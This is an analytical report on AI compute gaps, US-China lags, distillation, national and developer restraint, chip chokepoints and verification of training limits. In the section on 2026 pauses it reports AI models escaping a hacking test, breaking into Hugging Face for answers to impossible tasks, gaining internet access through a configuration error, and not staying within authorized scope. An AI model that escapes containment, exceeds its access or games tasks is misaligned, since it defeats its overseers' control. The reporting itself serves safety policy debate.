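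### Why greater efficiency doesn't remove the leader's advantage

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capability can spread while the leader stays ahead. Training gets cheaper because better chips provide more computing operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations. Their model combines the two:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

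The function f_h converts money into operations, f_a converts operations into performance, and both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford to reach a given capability (the access effect), and each developer, including those that already spend the most, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

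Suppose a leader has 72 units of compute and a follower has 10, and new methods cut the compute needed for any capability to a sixth. The follower's 10 units now do work that used to take 60, so it has nearly reached the leader's old position. But the leader's 72 units now do work that used to take 432, so the leader still has 7.2 times as much effective compute as the follower.

This advantage matters less once further improvement stops being useful, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. The same may be true of some office work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can be worth a lot.

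Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the companies that spend the most and reach others later. The lag therefore gives everyone else time to prepare. A model well behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per release.

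### How far behind the followers are

Most published estimates of the lag come from Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI published its estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated the lag independently.

| Follower | Test | Lag in months | Source |
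|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Same index | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Another index of benchmarks | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 | Epoch AI |
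| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI got its four-month figure by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date when the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open-weight model only has to score higher in 5% of simulated versions of the scores. If its score has to be higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also compares the average gap, 8 points on its index, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so four months is probably a low estimate.

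In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed. AISI warns that its results don't extend to other skills.

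Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 show how much a lag depends on what people measure. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Axios described as a rival to the leading American models on key benchmarks. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3, it was well behind those models at carrying out cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was still the best open-weight model they had tested.

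Public benchmarks may also understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Part of that difference may arise because some companies that host open-weight models for the testers run them badly.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The lowest estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training.

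A sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of a developer's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of:

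e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which model family k is taken from. The estimated fall is fourfold each year with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full uncertainty range is a factor of 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a higher estimate. It covers only models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or by about 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to some levels. This method suits the question of catching up because it tracks the least compute needed to reach a known level. But critics have argued that the estimate is too high, because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and many use more compute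 on each answer in place of training.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data.

### What a 7.2-fold gap implies

The American share of compute since 2022 is 7.2 times the Chinese share (72% against about 10%). Suppose a follower has 7.2 times less compute than the leader, never gets any more, and relies on efficiency alone. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold each year, the follower reaches the leader's starting position when g^t = 7.2, where t is the number of years. That gives:

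t = ln 7.2 ÷ ln g

The table also includes a much smaller developer, with 100 times less compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Years with 7.2 times less compute | Years with 100 times less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Most measured lags are shorter than this, partly because followers also get more compute. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to a figure quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If both sides grow at that rate and need six times less compute each year, the follower's lag is:

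ln 7.2 ÷ ln(6 × 4.1) ≈ 0.62 years

That is a little over seven months, close to the average for Chinese models. The match is partly luck, since Ho and colleagues' full range for g gives 4 to 17 months. Chinese training runs may also grow more slowly. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as its V3 did 16 months earlier, a growth rate of roughly 2.2 times per year. At that rate, a follower would need about nine months to reach the leader's starting position.

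A country's share of compute is also a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because companies divide the country's chips among many models, experiments and users. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used less than a quarter of GPT-5's training compute and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 about an eleventh. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much as GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored slightly lower. Epoch AI considers the GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max figures speculative, but they suggest that the run a follower has to match may be much smaller than the largest one the leader could carry out.

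The formula also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone, but some methods work best at large scale, which makes catching up harder. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at 10 to 50 times at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. If future progress is similar, followers will benefit less from it than the leader.

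### Copied methods and training on a rival's outputs

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with an eleventh of the compute should need about 16 months to catch up. The estimate of GPT-5's compute could be wrong, or Moonshot may have tuned its model to the benchmarks. But Moonshot could also learn from what the leaders had already done.

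Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up by copying its methods. Methods spread quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several companies produced their own within months.

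However, copying methods doesn't clearly favor the follower. The leader can also read the follower's published work and download its open-weight models. After learning about a method, the follower needs perhaps three months to train a new model, while the leader keeps improving.

Training on a stronger model's outputs helps the follower more. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice often called distillation. This requires little data by industry standards. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) to transfer much of its R1 model's ability to smaller models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using Claude's outputs this way, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

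How much compute distillation saves is uncertain, but Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. If it cut the 7.2-fold gap to 2.4-fold, a follower with fixed compute and a sixfold yearly efficiency gain would catch up in six months instead of 13. This doesn't count the same gain twice, because the sixfold estimate leaves out distilled models. MIRI's 16-fold rate probably includes some of the gain from distillation.

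Distillation also has limits. A small model can't absorb everything a large one can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A follower usually also has to train its model by trial and error on tasks, which takes additional compute. And a leader can stop distillation by keeping its best model to itself or choosing its customers carefully.

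### What a lag in months leaves out

A lag usually measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this differs from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. AISI's tests show why the difference matters. GLM-5.2 was comparable to models from late 2025 and early 2026, but in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen. AISI says its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

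Benchmarks can also hide differences in reliability, which matter more on long tasks. Suppose one model succeeds at each step of a task 99% of the time and another 97%. They look almost equal on a single step, but over 32 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the first finishes 72% of the time and the second 38%. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of AISI's simulated attack, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the cyber skills for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

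Even so, newer open-weight models seem useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable tasks, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly.

A country also needs enough chips to run its models for millions of users or agents. With the same model and 7.2 times less compute, a follower can run only about 139,000 agents for every million that the leader runs. Models that need less compute to run reduce this disadvantage. AISI estimates that a long cyber test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Prices also depend on profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to the number of chips required.

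Publishing a model's parameters shifts much of the work of running it to others. If a Chinese developer does this, American or European companies can run the model on their own chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release. Publishing parameters spreads the capability widely, but it doesn't give China more capacity to run AI for its own economy or army.

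AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a follower that has matched one model must run many more experiments to develop the next. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

### Whether compute will matter more when AI does the research

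Epoch AI expects that companies with more compute will be able to run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. It could also widen if AI systems produce far more ideas than people do, because testing those ideas will take more chips, and companies with more chips will learn faster. A leader could also use its best model internally for months before giving anyone else access, which would prevent followers from training on its outputs during that time.

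The opposing argument is that AI systems that do research will find ways to build AI with much less compute. Followers would have such systems too, since they can download open-weight models or build their own. *The Closing Window* warns that if efficiency keeps improving, developers could eventually train catastrophically dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, controlling compute would no longer prevent anyone from building such a model.

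In the simple model above, the result depends on who benefits from the faster research. If AI raises the yearly gain in efficiency from 6-fold to 36-fold for everyone, a follower with fixed compute reaches the leader's starting position in about six and a half months instead of 13. But the leader improves just as fast, so it still has 7.2 times as much effective compute. If only the leader gets the faster rate, its advantage grows from 7.2-fold to 43-fold within a year.

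Compute will therefore probably matter more for staying at the frontier and less for reaching any fixed level of capability, including a dangerous one. The measured lags can't yet confirm this. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from AI-assisted research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and it didn't rule out that a company with little compute could find a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

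## Whether one country's restraint can still slow AI development

People who oppose slowing down AI in one country usually argue that it would be futile, because others would carry on. The argument has four premises:

1. Others will build what the first country forgoes.
2. What they build is enough to reach the same capabilities.
3. They get there soon enough that nothing important changes.
4. Their choices don't depend on what the first country does.

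If any of these premises is false, restraint has some effect, though it may be too small to be worthwhile. The premise about replacement is mostly true of towns but much less true of countries. The premise about capabilities holds fairly well for any fixed level of capability, since Chinese developers have matched American models about seven months later with far less compute. Whether timing matters and whether rivals decide independently both depend on who holds back and what they withhold.

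### How much a country removes by not building

Suppose a country stops hosting data centers. If it would have held a share f of the world's compute, the leakage rate is L, and world compute grows g-fold a year, the world reaches any given total later by:

delay in years = −ln(1 − f × (1 − L)) ÷ ln g

The table uses a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year and Epoch AI's customs-based shares for China and the United States.

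| Country's share of world compute | Delay with no leakage | Delay if half leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a small country) | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10% (China) | 40 days | 20 days |
| 72% (United States) | 16 months | 6 months |

The formula also counts the country's old sites as gone, which overstates the delay at first. With growth this fast, those sites soon become a small part of the total.

The argument that one country's restraint is futile is about right for a small country when it comes to the pace of AI. Thirty such countries could make a difference together, even though no single country's choice would. If China held back, it would give up most of its own progress and slow AI development worldwide by about a month.

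Only the United States could delay AI development by many months by limiting the AI infrastructure it hosts, and only if the limit were national and lasted for years. An American limit could also affect capacity abroad, since Richardson and colleagues found that US companies run much of it.

These delays are in compute, but methods would keep improving in the meantime. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the American delay would fall from 16 months to under six. The delay would probably be somewhat longer, because researchers need compute to test new methods.

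### Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

A country with very little compute can still have a lot of influence if it controls a step in chipmaking.

| Step | Main companies | Country | Chinese alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Older machines, with several passes per layer |
| Making the logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
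| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei |

Making an advanced AI chip requires all of these steps, so a shortage at any one of them limits how many chips can be made. A buyer that ASML turns away can't get an EUV machine anywhere else. The Netherlands could therefore slow AI much more by withholding these machines than by refusing every data center on its territory. The effect would take years to appear, though, because chipmakers would keep using the machines they have. TSMC or the memory makers could cut the supply of chips within months.

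None of these countries is likely to act alone. Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defense, and American export law already covers many products that foreign companies make with American technology. In practice, the United States has the most influence over how anyone uses the chokepoints.

Export controls on China mostly change who gets the chips, because other customers take the ones Nvidia can't sell there. To slow AI everywhere, a supplier country would have to limit chip production. Leakage would then be low for several years, because nobody else could make the missing chips. But the chipmakers would lose sales, and no government that controls a chokepoint seems to want this.

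American supporters of controls have a different aim. Speaking for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor the United States could control in keeping China behind. Anthropic hopes that controls will give democracies "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a close race. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested that a lead built through export controls could also give American developers time to make their systems safe. He accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down, but said that with a two-year lead, for example, developers might take six months for this work.

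Using a chokepoint also gives the target a reason to replace it. Chip design seems the easiest to replace, since Google, Amazon and Huawei all design their own chips. China is making progress on memory but has no working substitute for ASML's machines. A limit on everyone's chips would give Europe and the Gulf states the same incentive China has now.

A future international agreement to limit AI would be easier to enforce while a few companies make all the best chips. If today's export controls speed up the Chinese alternatives, that advantage will be gone sooner. So far the controls seem to have delayed Chinese chipmaking more than they have helped it, so any harm to enforcement may be modest.

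### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Two of the leading American developers slowed parts of their work in 2026, which gives some evidence about developer restraint.

| Developer | What it held back | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks, announced August 18 |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 |
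| OpenAI | Training and tool use for its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced August 31 |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | Moved from November to at least January 2027 |

In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks by trial and error in simulated "environments". OpenAI's first pauses followed a July incident in which its models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that some of the test's tasks were deliberately impossible and that the models searched Hugging Face's servers for answers.

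According to Profile, OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the August pause and added monitoring that needs about 20% as much compute as the models it watches. World compute grows by 20% in a little over two months, so the extra compute is noticeable but manageable.

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company had teams of AI agents attack its defenses. The agents found unknown software flaws and escaped from their restricted environments. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying this took 11 days.

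Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. This delayed OpenAI only slightly, since the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on a public ranking by November 18.

Anthropic's latest delay was more deliberate. The company said on November 30 that no incident had caused the delay and that it wanted to protect its models better against theft and make them behave more reliably. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, though it had announced Claude Fable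 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

### What rivals did meanwhile

Google released models faster. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on September 27 on Arena, which ranks models by having users choose between their answers, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on October 29. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper model on November 18, Google's fourth in seven weeks. By November 22, Google held the top three places on Arena, and Meta's new Muse Wonder was fourth.

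Google can't have made Argon in response to OpenAI's September pause, because a frontier model takes months to train and Google released Argon at about the time OpenAI resumed. Google's releases show only that it didn't slow down to match OpenAI.

The companies that paused also kept a strong position. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon third on its index of several benchmarks, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. A leading developer can evidently pause for two weeks without losing its place. That is weak evidence about a six-month pause, which would be longer than the usual gap between American companies.

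Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). However, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason.

Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company told investors in a stock market filing on October 26 that it was delaying pre-training by more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. A rival deciding whether to match the delay would want better evidence than the filing.

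### Whether a few months matter

If some developers pause and others continue at their usual speed, the next level of capability is delayed by the length of the pause or by the time the closest continuing developer needs to catch up, whichever is shorter.

Suppose the leader's closest American rival is two months behind and the best Chinese developer eight months behind.

| Who pauses | For 6 weeks | For 6 months | For 12 months |
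|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company only | 6 weeks | 2 months | 2 months |
| All American companies | 6 weeks | 6 months | 8 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |

These gaps fit Amodei's account. ABC News reports that in November he put the usual gap between American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than a year, often less. A law that binds every American company can therefore delay the frontier several times as long as one company can. Under the same rule, a pause by developers in a small country doesn't delay the frontier, and neither does a pause by Chinese developers alone, because they are behind it.

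Anthropic's delay is about as long as Amodei's older idea would allow. That idea allowed a delay of six months with a two-year lead, or a quarter of the lead. With a lead of six to 12 months, a quarter is six weeks to three months.

Whether such a delay is useful depends on what developers do with it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. But by his figures, that is longer than the whole American lead, so the United States can't gain that much time unless it first gets much further ahead or China slows down too.

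A shorter delay could still prevent a particular disaster. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. If he is right, even two months of security work could help prevent that. A month of delay also holds back more progress than it used to. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

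Opponents of a slowdown say that a country could lose a war by falling even a few months behind. Anthropic has argued that a government could deploy a new military AI capability within weeks. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes this. Its author, who has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies spread, says they took far longer to change economies and armies. He also complains that the decisive moment Anthropic predicts always seems to be two years away.

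If he is right, a short pause would set the United States back less than opponents of a pause fear. The pause might still be useful, because one powerful model could cause an accident without being adopted across a whole economy or army.

### Whether rivals decide independently

Followers depend on the leader partly because they copy its methods and train on its models' answers. *America First* cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what keeps the Chinese developer Moonshot so close to the frontier despite having less compute. *America First* argues that if this estimate is anywhere near correct, slowing American developers would probably slow open-weight models elsewhere too.

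Suppose half of a Chinese developer's progress comes from learning from American models. If American progress stopped and nothing new remained to copy, an eight-month gap would take 16 months to close instead of eight. The true share is unknown, and the developer could keep learning from existing models for a while, so the extra time might be much less.

The effect of restraint also depends on what the leader withholds. Elon Musk answered Amodei's first essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Keeping a model private stops others from training on its answers, so it probably widens the company's lead over rivals, but it does little about accidents inside the company. A company that pauses training but keeps selling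 its best model stops creating new dangers while its rivals continue to learn from that model.

Companies respond to one another on some safety measures. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI promised the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes one way this happens. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

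Inviting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, though, and the companies may not be keeping even this promise in full. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that the companies let evaluators in but give them less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Google's run of releases suggests that rivals don't automatically slow down when one company does.

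*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's September essay, which proposed the slowdown and also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". To Beijing, the plan looked like an attempt to hold China back. Refusing to sell China chips and equipment may give American developers time to slow down, but it makes China less willing to join them.

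A Chinese pause could matter more by influencing Washington than by directly slowing the most advanced AI work. American officials often justify speed by pointing to China, and a pause they could verify would weaken that argument. An American pause might similarly reduce the pressure on Beijing, whose published plans are more about using AI in industry than about racing to superintelligence.

### Proposals for slowing down together

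Amodei's plan has three steps: companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and then the United States seeks an agreement with China. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants stronger protection against model theft and unauthorized distillation, so that China can't overtake the United States.

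According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei lists several levels of cooperation for the final step. Countries could ban clearly dangerous uses, test models together before release, or limit how quickly AI improves itself. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest to achieve, and he doubts it is possible soon because a country could cheat.

His most concrete proposal is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. If a new generation takes six months and the wait adds its full length, the cycle grows to eight or nine months and progress slows by 25 to 33%. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which by the same reasoning slows progress by about 7%. These estimates are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. A law would at least apply the wait to every American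 rival at the same time.

In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes the debate that followed about when it would be wise to use that capacity. People could support the letter without agreeing that the time had come, which may explain why so many signed it.

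A report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States prepare ways to verify any AI limits it agrees on with China, while Congress makes it easier to build data centers at home. These goals are compatible because a country can inspect the data centers it hosts. However, more American capacity would make a later slowdown more expensive, because more companies would be paying for idle chips.

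Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If a single winner takes everything, even a short pause is a serious risk. But his administration's September accord with the large AI companies supports outside evaluation, so he seems to object mainly to slowing down.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to go much further than Amodei. Its researchers believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so winning the race would be as disastrous as losing it. In 2025 they proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs and the research that makes dangerous AI easier to build, but let people keep using existing models. According to a Fudan University study of Anthropic's position, the company's earlier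 idea of a pause also required leading developers in several countries to begin it together, with effective verification.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely more on threats than on agreements to restrain states. They argue that a state won't let a rival gain overwhelming power through AI if it can sabotage the attempt. The threatened state might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. If every state expects such an attack, none has much to gain from rushing. The three authors call this deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

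The main attraction of their proposal is that it needs no trust and little formal cooperation. But the attacker has to notice the dangerous project in time, and progress inside an AI company is much harder to see than a missile silo. A mistaken attack could also start a war. The spread of AI infrastructure makes both problems worse, because a project could use data centers in several countries, some of which have no part in the dispute.

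### How inspectors could verify a limit

An agreement to limit training needs a measure that inspectors can check, and most proposals use the number of computing operations. MIRI's proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what researchers think it took to train GPT-4. It would also require any linked group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility.

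The two numbers fit together. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training typically uses perhaps 40% of that. The time needed to reach the limit is:

time = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4)

Sixteen chips would take about five years to break the limit. A group of 758 chips, roughly the number that a foreign data center can rent to Chinese companies under the November export rule, would take 39 days. Inspectors can therefore ignore very small groups of chips for a while, but they cannot ignore every group below the American threshold.

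Verification would start with finding the chips. Inspectors could record each one as it leaves the factory and follow it to its data center. Satellite images and electricity use reveal large sites. The Chip Security Act, which Amodei supports, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location, which would help inspectors find chips that are moved later.

Inspectors also have to learn what the chips are doing. A developer could save copies of its model at intervals during training, and inspectors could repeat short stretches of the run to confirm that the records are genuine. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a hidden project uses a share f of the chips at declared sites and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding it is:

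1 − (1 − f)^n

If a hidden project uses 1% of the chips, checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the project's chips. Evaluators inside the companies and employees willing to report violations could catch projects missing from the records.

Random checks are useless for chips that nobody has declared. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform 10^24 operations in about an hour. The owner would have to spread them across very many sites or keep them at one very conspicuous site, but records that missed this many chips could undermine an agreement.

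The spread of chipmaking makes limits on AI development harder to verify. As long as TSMC makes nearly all the best chips, inspectors need the records of one company and its customers. As SMIC, CXMT and Huawei expand, inspectors also need records from Chinese factories, which Beijing has good reasons to keep secret. And as AI infrastructure spreads to more countries and operators, more governments have to admit inspectors.

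Better methods would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run that takes 10^24 operations today will take about 2.8 × 10^22 in two years. Sixteen H100s could then finish it in 51 days instead of five years. MIRI's agreement would restrict research for this reason. Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips and would require far more intrusive inspection.

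A limit that only has to hold for a year or two is easier to maintain than a permanent ban, because the largest training runs still need very large sites that few companies can build. A permanent ban would have to keep working as hardware gets cheaper and training methods steadily improve.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China are still far from discussing inspections. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both official accounts, which are almost identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where Beijing says AI. Neither mentions a limit on training or chips.

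Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the AI agreement was part of an eight-point package that also covered tariffs and trade. A trade dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks.

The governments planned their next exchange for November. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 11 that the dialogue was established and that he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Joint work on testing would be close to Amodei's second level of cooperation.

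For the incident channel to work, each government would first have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

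IFP recommends that American officials also use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful. He thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up.
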